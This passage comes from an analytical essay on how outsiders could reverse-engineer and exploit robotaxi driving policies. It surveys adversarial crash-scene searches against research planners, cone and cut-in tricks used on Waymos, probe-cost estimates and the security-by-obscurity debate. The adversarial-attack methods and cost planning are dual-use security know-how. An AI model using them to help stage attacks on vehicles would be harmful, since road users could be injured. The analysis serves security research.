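The search then adjusted the steering and acceleration of one other vehicle to make it collide with the surrogate. To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, it sorted attacks into a grid of 25 cells by timing and angle of approach, and kept the closest encounter in each cell. For every attack, a separate program looked for an escape path that would clear the other vehicle by at least 4 metres after a one-second delay. The researchers discarded the 15% of attacks for which it found none.

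Producing 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours of search per planner, and rendering the finished scenes took another 70. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search with the real planner, which they didn't run, would have taken roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. This is close to the 4,200 GPU-hours needed for 50 scenes with about 60 candidates each, at 1.4 GPU-hours per candidate. Because that search would have rendered the scenes along the way, it is fairer to compare it with the total of 100 GPU-hours than with the 30 for search alone. The saving is then a factor of 43 rather than 143.

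When the researchers rendered the attack scenes and ran the unmodified planners in them, SparseDrive hit the attacking vehicle in 32 of 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. In ordinary recorded scenes, 60% to 67% of the collisions that the surrogates predicted were real, and the surrogates missed nearly half of the planners' actual collisions.

An outsider would presumably do worse, because this surrogate contained the target's own planning head, and someone without the weights would have to replace it with a guess. But a success rate of about half is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If five attack scenes each had a 52% chance of working, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.48⁵, or about 97%. Repeated attempts are easy in a simulator. On a road, each failed attempt takes time, may hurt someone, and is likely to be recorded by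 the car's cameras.

### What retraining revealed about transfer

Seyam and colleagues next mixed the 50 scenes into each planner's training data, with the escape as the correct answer, and retrained only the planning head. They also retrained each planner on the scenes found against the other. For comparison, they used 50 scripted scenes with stationary or oncoming vehicles, which weren't aimed at either planner. The table gives collision rates in a separate simulator, averaged over three runs for the retrained planners.

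| Training scenes added | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Found against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Found against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 34.3% |

Each planner's own scenes roughly halved its collision rate. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points with its own scenes but by only 6.7 with SparseDrive's, or 37% as much. Far more of the benefit carried over to SparseDrive, which improved by 15.8 points with its own scenes and by 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's, or 78% as much.

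These percentages measure how much a planner learns from another planner's difficult scenes, not the share of attacks that transfer. Nobody counted how often DiffusionDrive crashed in the scenes found against SparseDrive. But a planner that already handled those scenes well would have little to learn from them, so the figures are reasonable indirect evidence of transfer.

Another experiment in the same paper strengthens the evidence on DiffusionDrive. The scripted scenes had used a different program to supply the correct answers. When the researchers gave those scenes the same kind of escape as in their own scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was also 30.8%. Scenes aimed at SparseDrive were therefore no better for DiffusionDrive than scripted scenes that weren't aimed at any planner. The information the search had gained about SparseDrive in particular seems to have been useless for DiffusionDrive.

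This result covers two planners and one attacking vehicle at a time, with no pedestrians or cyclists. The large difference between the two directions suggests that a third planner could easily give a different figure.

### Traffic that troubles several planners

Two other studies from 2026 found effects that carried over more evenly. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained simulated traffic to hinder a planner called Plan-R1, with at most two vehicles attacking at once. They then tested seven planners in that traffic, including Plan-R1 and a version of it retrained to handle such attacks. All seven scored lower than in normal simulated traffic, and the average fell from 70.24 to 67.46 on a 100-point scale that combines safety, progress and comfort.

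Plan-R1 lost the most, 4.15 points. The five planners unrelated to it lost 2.43 on average, so about 59% of the effect transferred. These five used a variety of methods, including hand-written rules, so the traffic's effect is unlikely to depend on a detail of Plan-R1's network.

The hostile traffic mostly obstructed the planners rather than causing crashes. All seven planners made less progress and came closer to other vehicles, but their scores for avoiding collisions barely changed, and two planners' scores improved slightly. Obstruction may transfer better than crashes because any careful planner has to slow down for a vehicle that crowds it, whereas a crash requires a particular mistake.

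Xiao and colleagues also tested the same attacker against two other planners. The careful driver would have avoided 88.7% of the original planner's collisions, and 87.8% and 86.0% of the other two planners' collisions. The attacker therefore kept producing avoidable crashes, but these percentages are shares of the collisions that occurred, so they don't measure how often it produced them.

In both studies, the attacking vehicles react to what the planner does at each moment. In the Stuttgart and AdvSim studies, they follow fixed movements chosen to suit one planner's responses, so they may miss a car whose planner brakes half a second earlier. That may explain part of the difference. If so, a human driver improvising in traffic would also have an advantage over a vehicle following fixed movements.

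Planners can share a weakness in their design even if a particular attack doesn't transfer. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) misled all four planners it tested by altering camera images, with full access to the planners' weights. All four score a fixed list of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one without a further safety check.

### Exploiting caution on the street

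People on the street can guess the most important regularity without a simulator: a robotaxi will usually stop when its software can't determine whether it can go. The Denver man who stopped Waymos with traffic cones in autumn 2026 relied on this. A trick like his probably works equally well on every car running the same version of the software, whereas human drivers differ, and one of them might get out and move the cones.

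The Denver incidents show that the response was dependable enough for one person to use it repeatedly. They don't give a success rate, because news reports cover the cars that got stuck and rarely mention those that got past. Waymo can't just remove the rule, because a car that drove through cones would be dangerous at roadworks.

Waymo's difficulty with cones was publicly known. Wan and colleagues' 2022 paper describes an earlier passenger video in which a Waymo stood for more than ten minutes at cones that weren't blocking the road, and other drivers had to go round it in the oncoming lane. The display in the car showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, though they had no official explanation. The car requested remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come.

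In PlanFuzz's simulations, cars stopped even though their path was clear, so stopping a car does not always require blocking its path. Nobody has published such a test on today's robotaxis, so whether they would stop in comparable scenes is unknown.

### Drivers who cut in

Some drivers say they cut in front of robotaxis because they expect the cars to give way. According to press reports from 2016 and 2019 that Wan and colleagues cite, Waymo, Volvo and Uber all said that people had bullied or might bully their automated cars. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of the cars' timidity.

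These accounts show that some people cut in front of robotaxis, or at least say they do. They don't show whether this happens to robotaxis more than to other cars, because human drivers often get cut off too. Finding out would require recording how often drivers cut in when they have the chance, for robotaxis and for ordinary cars on the same streets. If the true rates were 15% and 10%, a study would need about 690 such chances for each kind of car to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, far more than the dozen successes a driver might remember.

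Comparing marked and unmarked self-driving cars would be a useful experiment. According to one of the press reports, Volvo intended to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't try to bully them. If drivers cut in less often on unmarked cars than on marked ones running the same software, their beliefs about automated cars would probably explain the difference. If drivers cut in equally often on both, they might just be responding to a slow car with a large gap in front of it.

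There is less controlled evidence, and none of it comes from public roads. The 2019 online experiment on bullying simulated automated cars is good evidence that people learn to exploit a predictable yielding rule, and that they mostly stop when doing so no longer benefits them. Nobody in an online game can be hurt or fined, so the experiment probably overstates how many people would try this in traffic.

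A self-driving car may not give way even when it has seen you. In tests by Seyam and colleagues, the unmodified DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle and then hit it in 52.5% of frontal encounters and 50% of those from the side. It hit only 6.8% of stationary vehicles after detecting them. DiffusionDrive is a research planner, the encounters were designed to be dangerous, and a commercial robotaxi should do far better. But the results show that detecting a vehicle and avoiding it are separate abilities. A driver who has cut in successfully many times has learned how the car responds to ordinary cut-ins, but not how it would respond to an unusually tight one or after the next software update.

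Stopping or delaying a cautious car looks much easier than making it crash, because a planner can respond to many kinds of doubtful situation by slowing down, which gives an attacker many ways to cause a delay. Crashes may depend on narrow conditions, as the isolated failures found at Five AI suggest. The searches loosely fit this pattern, although they tested different planners and counted success differently.

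### Fifty cars on one street

In one well-known prank, people ordered about 50 Waymos to the same street at once. The prank also exploited a regularity, but only the very simple one that a robotaxi goes where a customer sends it. The cars would have filled the street even if they had all driven faultlessly.

Even a perfect copy of the driving policy would describe only how one car behaves once it has a destination, so it would not have revealed the weakness. The weakness was in the dispatch system, which decides how many cars to send to a place. Waymo could fix it there by limiting the number of bookings for one street, without changing how its cars follow, merge or stop.

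The backlog of requests for remote help during the San Francisco power cut was the same type of failure, because a request from a single car would have caused little trouble. Testing one car at a time would reveal neither weakness, however many traffic situations the test covered.

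## How much effort each goal takes

The effort of reverse-engineering a driving policy depends mostly on how many probes the outsider needs and how long each one takes. For *n* probes:

hours = *n* × *t*

cost = *n* × (*f* + *t* × *p* × *w*) + *F*

Here *t* is the time per probe in hours, *f* is a direct expense such as a fare, *p* is the number of people each probe occupies, *w* is their hourly pay, and *F* is the cost of equipment. Effort also includes skill and the risk of detection, which are harder to express in dollars. If the operator or the police have an independent chance *q* of noticing each probe, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.1%, that is about 6% over 60 probes and 91% over 2,400.

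### The price of a probe

The simplest way to be sure of meeting a robotaxi is to book one. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives average San Francisco fares of $19.69 for Waymo and $8.17 for Tesla, based on data the price-comparison app Obi collected in late 2025. Tesla's fares had risen by 41% by April 2026, according to Tullahoma News' *Obi Releases New Data On Tesla Robotaxi Pricing In San Francisco* (2026), which would make the average about $11.50. TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, charged nothing in the city in September.

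A probe with a lower fare can still take more effort. Molla reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* that the average wait for a Tesla was nearly 16 minutes, compared with three to six for the other services. Tesla's Bay Area cars also had a human driver on board at the time, whose interventions could have spoiled a record of the software's behaviour.

Waymo rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If the wait and the ride together take about 20 minutes, one fare covers two ten-minute probes, at $9.85 each. Two people, one riding and one driving another car, add $10 per probe at an assumed $30 an hour each, for a total of about $20.

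A bystander pays no fare but has to wait for a car to come past. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, lists more than 1,200 Waymos across more than 330 square miles around San Francisco, and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in one quarter, or roughly 170 miles per car per day. If each square mile contains about 20 miles of street, a Waymo passes a typical point in the San Francisco area about 31 times a day, or once every 46 minutes. The wait would be much shorter on a busy street. Phoenix has about 500 cars over 350 square miles, so the typical wait there would be about two hours.

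Someone who owns the car can repeat a scene at will. Tesla's Cybercab opened for orders at $29,990 with a mandatory subscription, according to a headline on Motor1. If hiring a test track and GPS instruments costs $3,000 a day, 48 probes in an eight-hour day cost about $63 each before wages. That is more than the fares, but the track gives much better control of the scene. This isn't possible with Waymo's cars, because Waymo owns them all.

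Simulation takes far less effort for anyone who can run the planner. The AdvSim search needed about 375 runs for each additional collision. Those runs took roughly 20 minutes on one graphics processor, which would cost less than a dollar at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. On a road, 375 ten-minute probes would take more than 62 hours.

### The bill for the toy planner

By these figures, reverse-engineering the toy planner takes little effort if the outsider knows its form and a lot if they have to check every condition.

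| Task | Probes | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find *T*, *G* and *W* when the form is known and the car always responds the same way | 8 | 1.3 | $160 |
| Find one threshold, with ten tries at each step | 60 | 10 | $1,200 |
| Find it in one condition and spot-check 39 others | 840 | 140 | $16,700 |
| Search for it separately in all 40 conditions | 2,400 | 400 | $47,600 |

The next table starts from the 2,400 probes and 400 hours in the last row and changes one assumption at a time.

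| Changed assumption | Probes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each step instead of ten | 240 | 40 |
| 5 minutes a probe | 2,400 | 200 |
| 30 minutes a probe | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Threshold to within 0.01 seconds instead of 0.1 | 3,600 | 600 |
| One extra yes-or-no variable | 4,800 | 800 |
| Response also depends on the previous condition | 96,000 | 16,000 |

Memory matters most by far, since 16,000 hours is about eight years of full-time work for one crew. More precision takes little extra effort, because each halving of the range takes only one more step. Fares matter less than memory or precision. Free rides would only cut the cost of 2,400 probes from $47,600 to $24,000 and wouldn't save any time.

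Remote staff would also interfere with some of the results. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the same quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The 1,200 rides needed for 2,400 probes would cover 5,100 miles, so the outsider should expect about 25 stops even without doing anything unusual. Staged scenes would probably cause more, and at each stop somebody at the company might notice the scene.

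An observer would need to cover 30,000 miles to be fairly sure of seeing a rare response that occurs once every 10,000 miles. For a Waymo passenger, that would take about 7,100 rides and $139,000 in fares. Waymo's California cars together covered the same distance roughly every two hours.

### How long the answer stays true

A description of a policy is useful only while the software still behaves that way. Waymo doesn't publish a fixed timetable for its updates, but Waymo (2023) wrote that a single update could sometimes resolve a problem from "just a couple of weeks ago". Each new version must also pass an internal readiness review before the company uses it (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020).

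Waymo's recall filings with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, give better evidence of how long particular behaviours last. The three faults in this table lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Fault | First event given in the filing | Update reached the fleet | Time between the first event and the end of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | About 2 years |
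| Moving off before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | 22 September 2025 | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 | 11 weeks |

The gate fault described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) may have been even older, since the affected software dates back to March 2022. Waymo had identified the fault as an area for improvement before the regulator began asking questions. The filing lists 16 collisions and no injuries, which may explain why the fix was slow.

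Waymo responded much faster to the school-bus fault. It decided on 30 October 2025 to send out a fix "outside of the normal software release cadence", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and every affected car had it 18 days later. A crew working 40 hours a week would need ten weeks for 2,400 probes, so Waymo would have fixed the fault before they finished. The 60-probe search would take less than two days.

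An outsider also has to recheck the policy after each update. Repeating a random sample of 59 probes takes about ten hours, or about 120 hours a year if updates are monthly. The rollouts in the table took 12 to 49 days, during which the fleet ran a mixture of versions.

Operators can also stop a behaviour without changing the software that causes it. At the time of the November 2026 recalls, Waymo had no software fix yet for the closed freeway lanes, so it took its cars off freeways. It had already finished the update for police hand signals on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. NHTSA describes an earlier recall over flooded roads, in which Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it was still developing a remedy.

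An attacker who exploits a weakness in public may have less time to use it, because publicity gives the operator a reason to remove it. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic near San Francisco. A passenger's video of the attempt drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Twelve days after the attempt, Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country. The video wasn't the only reason, since Rivers reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November and a ban by California's regulator.

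### What survives an update

Some responses should last through many software updates because the law or basic safety requires them. For example, a robotaxi has to stop at red lights, at roadworks and for pedestrians in its path, although the exact distance or waiting time may change between versions.

Driving style is less durable. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that used to wait politely at stop signs and let other drivers in, but had begun to take their turn more quickly and pass closer to obstacles. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars become disruptive. The cars would also now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, so anyone who had timed how long a Waymo waits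 behind one would have had to repeat the measurements.

People noticed the change without running any tests. One pedestrian guessed that Waymo had reprogrammed its cars after one accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. A customer who had ridden for nearly 50 hours since May 2024, equivalent to about 300 ten-minute probes, found that the cars now handled downtown San Francisco about as well as an Uber driver. That much riding was enough to notice a change in style, but not to measure a threshold in particular conditions.

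A software change can accidentally break a response that the law requires. Waymo's cars have long had features to keep them from obstructing buses. In August 2025 the company changed how its software predicts the movements of other road users, and the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a Waymo waiting for a school bus as being in the way, so the car drove on. An outsider who had carefully established that Waymos stay stopped for school buses would have been wrong for about two months, because of a change to a different part of the software.

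The behaviour also continued after the fix for that particular cause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told the regulator about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. At least one had a different cause, the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin that January. Waymo replied that its cars had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

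The freeway fault also returned in some form. The June 2026 update was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones and slow the car when it might be in one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The closed-lane incidents began again about three months later. An outsider should therefore test whether a weakness remains after a recall, and whether an old description of it still applies.

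### Who could afford the effort

A prankster could run about 60 probes in a weekend, enough to establish one regularity. They may not need to run any, because news reports and online videos already document some of the car's most dependable responses, such as stopping for traffic cones.

A criminal group could easily pay for 60 probes, but it might need a response that works almost every time. If a car responds as expected in all ten tries, an observer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above 74%. Raising that lower bound to 95% takes 59 successes in a row. If each try had a 1% chance of attracting attention, 59 tries would have a 45% chance of attracting it at least once. The cars' cameras would also provide evidence for the police. A well-known response is therefore more attractive to criminals than a subtle one, because nobody needs to test it.

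For a competitor, $47,600 is a small amount, and its own test cars already record the Waymos they meet. It could be worth spending a few hundred hours studying how another company's cars handle difficult junctions. Staging a series of merges would be harder to justify, because it could lead to a lawsuit or a crash.

A state could pay for the 96,000 probes needed when a response also depends on the previous condition. Fifty crews working 40 hours a week could finish them in eight weeks, the time Waymo took to remove the school-bus fault. But fifty crews staging scenes around one company's cars would be easy to notice. A state with that much money could also buy cars, build a test site or try to steal the software, and it would probably learn more from any of these than from those probes on public roads.

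### How much AI agents help

AI agents can now do most of the desk work, including tracking vehicles in video, fitting models and deciding which scene would be most informative to stage next. Suppose this work takes a person 80 hours, or 8 hours if they supervise an agent instead. Using an agent then cuts the total time for a 60-probe study by 80%, from 90 hours to 18. It cuts the time for a 2,400-probe study by only 15%, from 480 hours to 408, because nearly all of that time is spent driving.

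An agent can't speed up a ten-minute probe, cause a power cut or make a school bus appear. It also can't do much better than bisection when the form of the rule is known. A probe with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities, so finding a threshold among 40 intervals takes at least six probes, the number bisection uses.

Agents could still reduce the number of conditions to test. If an agent worked out from existing recordings that a threshold was probably the same everywhere, the outsider could try the 840-probe plan instead of the 2,400-probe one and save 260 hours. Agents also reduce the skill required, which probably helps pranksters and criminals more than companies and states that already employ engineers.

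### Comparing the five goals

Finding one regularity sometimes takes no probes. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that Austin's school district had videos of Waymos illegally passing its buses 20 times since term began in August 2025. The count began before the faulty release was widely used, so the videos may show more than one fault. An outsider who has to test a suspected response can reasonably expect to need 10 to 60 probes.

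Recovering a policy's parameters can also be quick when its form is already known. A 15-minute drive was enough to recover the time gap used by an SUV's cruise control. Finding a merging threshold in traffic takes more effort, as shown in the table below.

The effort needed to recover an objective depends on how many features it has. For the two weights in the parked-van example, 100 scenes on each of the two streets would give an estimate of 1.56 for the penalty for a second of delay, with a 95% margin of about ±1.0. That margin is wide, and halving it would take 800 scenes in total. A planner with ten features would need at least ten kinds of scene, or at least 1,000 scenes with 100 of each kind.

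There is much less evidence on what a full copy would require. The Klask clone used the equivalent of 139 hours of driving, and traffic varies far more than a tabletop game, so 1,000 to 10,000 hours is a plausible guess for ordinary driving, though nobody knows whether that would be enough. Recording from inside robotaxis would cost about $120 per hour of driving, assuming each 15 minutes of driving takes one fare and 20 minutes of one person's time.

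In the table below, M means measured, C calculated and J judged. The calculated figures are based on ten minutes and about $20 per probe, and leave out equipment and analysis. "Confidence" means how much the outsider could trust the result.

| Goal | Probes | Hours | Cost | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action in every state | No finite number is enough (C) | No limit (C) | No limit (C) | Code and weights (J) | None from observation alone (C) |
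| High-fidelity copy in ordinary traffic | None staged, only recordings (J) | 1,000–10,000 (J) | $120,000–$1.2 million (J) | Passenger or owner (J) | Low (J) |
| Parameters of a known form | 60–2,400 per threshold (C) | 10–400 (C) | $1,200–$48,000 (C) | Other driver and passenger, or owner (J) | High if the form is right (J) |
| Objective with ten known features | At least 1,000 (C) | At least 167 (C) | At least $20,000 (C) | Owner or simulator (J) | Low in new kinds of scene (J) |
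| One regularity, by passive observation | 0, with 20 videos (M) | Not recorded | Not recorded | Bystander (M) | High that it happens, low on the cause (J) |
| One regularity, by staged tests | 10–60 (C) | 1.7–10 (C) | $200–$1,200 (C) | Other driver or passenger (J) | High until the next update (J) |

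## Whether keeping a planner secret protects it

Companies keep their planners secret mainly to stay ahead of competitors, but they may also hope that attackers will struggle with a car they don't understand. The argument that secrecy gives little protection against attackers goes like this:

1. The car's behaviour is on public view.
2. Watching or testing that behaviour is enough to infer what an attacker needs.
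3. Attackers can afford the effort.
4. What they learn stays valid long enough to use.
5. A defence that relies on their ignorance is therefore weak.

The argument is convincing when an attacker needs to find only one regularity in the car's behaviour, but much less convincing when someone wants to copy the whole policy.

### Objections to each step

Observers can see what a self-driving car does, but they often can't see what caused it. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus because of a remote agent's answer, which nobody on the street could see. Attackers can tolerate some of this uncertainty, though. If a hidden input prevents a response one time in ten, an attacker who knows only the visible trigger still succeeds nine times in ten.

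Anyone who knows that a car stops for traffic cones also knows how to delay it. But knowing how a car responds may well not be enough to make it crash, because crashes seem to depend on narrow conditions. The best published surrogate, by Seyam and colleagues, contained the target's own planning head, which an outsider lacks because the company keeps it secret.

A few dozen probes don't cost much money, but they may cause an injury or lead to an arrest. Those risks fall mostly on the first person to find a response, since everyone else can learn it from the video. Keeping the planner secret makes that first discovery harder, but it doesn't make the response harder to trigger again.

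Some of the easiest responses to exploit, such as stopping at roadworks, are also among the least likely to change when the software is updated. Updates are the main reason to doubt that knowledge of a planner's behaviour lasts.

Even weak protection stops some people, so keeping a planner secret is reasonable as an extra layer if the car is safe without it and the secrecy does little harm. How much harm it does depends on how many faults outsiders would otherwise have found and reported.

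| Step in the argument | Full copy of the policy | One regularity |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is on public view | Only partly, because memory, maps and remote answers are hidden | Yes, if the trigger is visible |
| Observation is enough | Not for rare situations | Often |
| The effort is affordable | Perhaps for a large company or a state | For almost anyone |
| The knowledge lasts | Doubtful, because updates arrive during the recording | Often, if safety or the law requires the response |
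| Protection from secrecy | Substantial | Slight |

### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

*Security by obscurity* is protection that depends on the attacker not knowing how a system works. The classic case against it comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

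Kerckhoffs used "secret" to refer to the tables, codebooks and machines rather than the key, the short piece of information that correspondents agree on and can change. Too many officers would have to carry the equipment for it to stay secret, and the enemy might capture it in any engagement. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He rejected an Austrian colonel's ingenious device because it depended on secrecy, even though it seemed unbreakable.

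Kerckhoffs also answered an objection much like the one about software updates. Some officers thought a cipher needed to resist attack for only three or four hours, because battlefield orders soon lose their value and the army could change its key. He replied that some messages, such as those from a besieged town, matter for longer. He added that once the enemy had worked out a key, they could immediately read every later message that used it, and he doubted that an army would change its keys reliably during a long campaign.

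The point about later messages applies well to a robotaxi fleet, because all cars with the same software respond alike. The point about changing keys applies less well, since a company can update thousands of cars over the air in a few weeks, though an update usually leaves most of the rules unchanged.

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon adopted the same principle as an assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*: "the enemy knows the system being used". He assumed that the enemy knows every transformation the cipher could apply to a message and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose.

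Shannon gave two replies to the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. First, uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. A codebreaker who can't tell which of three ciphers the sender used can give each a probability and work from there. Second, assuming that the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe. It is also realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually.

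An outsider can treat the form of a planner's rules in the same way, as one more unknown to narrow down with probes.

### What would count as the key

Petitcolas (2023) argues in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any security system should have as few secrets as possible and that they should be easy to replace. A cipher key meets both conditions, but nothing in a driving policy clearly does.

The toy planner's three numbers are small and easy to change, but a few probes can reveal them. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and no known shortcut makes the search practical, even for an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted. Older ciphers were more like the toy planner, in that a little data could be enough to break them. Shannon estimated that about 30 intercepted letters are enough to solve a simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet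 for another.

A neural planner's weights are harder to infer, but they resemble the codebook that Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to abandon, because every car carries a copy and a thief who extracts one has the whole fleet's policy. Encrypting the weights helps only up to a point, since the car has to decrypt them to drive. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, describes the same problem with DVDs. The key to the film must be on the disc, or nobody could play it, so the protection depends on hiding where the key is. Waymo can at least restrict physical access to its cars, which a company that sells its cars can't do.

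The nearest thing a planner could have to a cryptographic key would be a new random choice each time, such as whether to let a particular driver merge. An outsider could know the probabilities and still not know the next choice, just as the enemy in Shannon's model of cryptography knows how likely each key is but not which one is in use.

The analogy with ciphers still fails, because traffic has no equivalent of the intended recipient who holds the key. A pedestrian who wants to cross safely and a prankster who wants to stop the car see the same vehicle and need to predict the same response. Shannon remarks that in a system with only one possible key, "the decipherer and cryptanalyst in this case possess the same information", so there is no secrecy. A car predictable enough for everyone to be safe around it is close to that case.

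This makes Kerckhoffs's conclusion more relevant to driving, even though his remedy is unavailable. A car's designer has to assume that people will learn the car's visible responses, but has no equivalent of the secret key that a cipher designer can rely on after publishing the method.

### Hidden pits and repeated attacks

The legal scholar Peter Swire examined when secrecy helps a defence in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He starts with a pit covered by leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but badly against anyone who has heard about it. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they can tell others. The first two columns below follow Swire's examples, and the third applies his questions to a robotaxi.

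| | Hidden pit | Packaged software | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Perhaps one | Practically unlimited | Many, but each takes minutes and may have witnesses |
| What an attempt teaches | Where the pit is, if the attacker survives | Whether the attack works | How the car responded, but often not why |
| Sharing with others | Possible, for survivors | Instant, online | Instant, often with video |

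A robotaxi falls between the other two, but it becomes more like software when people share what they learn, because hundreds of people who each try something once can together learn as much as one person who tries hundreds of times.

Swire later developed the idea into a grid, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, with one axis for how much a disclosure helps attackers and the other for how much it helps defenders. Secrecy tends to be better where defenders can identify one another and a chain of command can put improvements in place, as in an army. Disclosure tends to be better where many outsiders need to protect themselves and nobody can reach them all privately.

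A company that owns its whole fleet has a decent case for keeping the weights secret, because they would help an attacker a lot and nobody outside the company could install a fix. The case for hiding known faults is much weaker, because other people can take precautions. A school district that knows robotaxis sometimes pass stopped school buses can warn its drivers, and the police can learn which hand signals a car misreads.

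Swire's model uses no numbers. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls it "semi-mathematical" because it ranks factors, such as how much an attacker learns from each attack, only as high or low. Swire concluded in the paper's announcement, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), that secrecy often helps security and often hurts it.

Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity raised a more serious objection in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004). He argued that looking for flaws in a program is nothing like storming a fort, because researchers can run the program on their own machines and return it to any earlier state. They can therefore try as many attacks as they like before going near a real target. Swire had replied that some software runs only on other people's systems, where attackers lack continuous access. Aitel accepted web applications as an exception, but thought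 such cases too few to support a general rule.

An attacker without a copy of a robotaxi's planner has to experiment in traffic, while someone who stole the planner could test it thousands of times without anyone noticing. Secrecy therefore gives real protection against attacks that need a long search, which probably include most ways of causing a crash. It does almost nothing to stop attackers from exploiting a response that people have already seen the car make.

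### Attackers who have to think

Pavlovic defends a different kind of obscurity. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will find any practical attack that exists. He thinks the second assumption overestimates attackers, who still have to devise an attack even when they can read the code. He proposes measuring how many steps it takes to derive an attack from a description of the system.

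This is a reasonable point, but it gives little support to hiding the planner. Pavlovic concedes that reverse engineering is usually easy compared with breaking a good cipher, and his proposal assumes that attackers can already read the system's code but will struggle to work out an attack. A planner whose failures were rare and hard to derive would be well protected in his sense even if its maker published it.

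Pavlovic also describes a game in which an attacker and a defender with equal forces fight over territory. The attacker can see where the border is weakest and push there, so a defender who only repairs it loses. The defender can win in the long run by giving up a little ground to watch how the attacker moves. Pavlovic warns that the model is crude, since its attacker always takes the bait. But robotaxi companies are well placed to observe attackers, because their cars already record the people around them.

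### What companies want to hide

Security may not be the main reason for secrecy. A later article by Swire, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes security motives from competitive ones. These motives are largely independent, so a company can have good commercial reasons to hide something even when disclosing it would improve safety.

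Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles in January 2022 to keep parts of its application for a driverless permit secret, mostly for competitive reasons. Someone had requested the application under the state's public-records law and then challenged the parts Waymo had blacked out, which covered how the cars handle certain road conditions and emergencies, when a human steps in, and how the company analyses collisions. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets and that releasing them would discourage companies from investing in the technology. A court in Sacramento granted an injunction that February, so the passages stayed hidden.

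Much of that material is hard to learn by watching cars on the street. A competitor can time how long a Waymo waits behind a lorry, but can't observe the rule for when a person takes part in the decision. Secrecy protects such information fairly well, but it also withholds it from safety researchers and local officials, who could use it to work out why a car behaved badly.

### Faults that outsiders miss

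The usual case for openness is that more people can look for faults and report them. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this argument mathematically. In the model, hackers choose which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit or sell them. A closed system takes more effort to examine than an open one, and bad hackers tend to gain more from a discovery than good ones. A hacker's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their skill relative to everyone else examining the same system.

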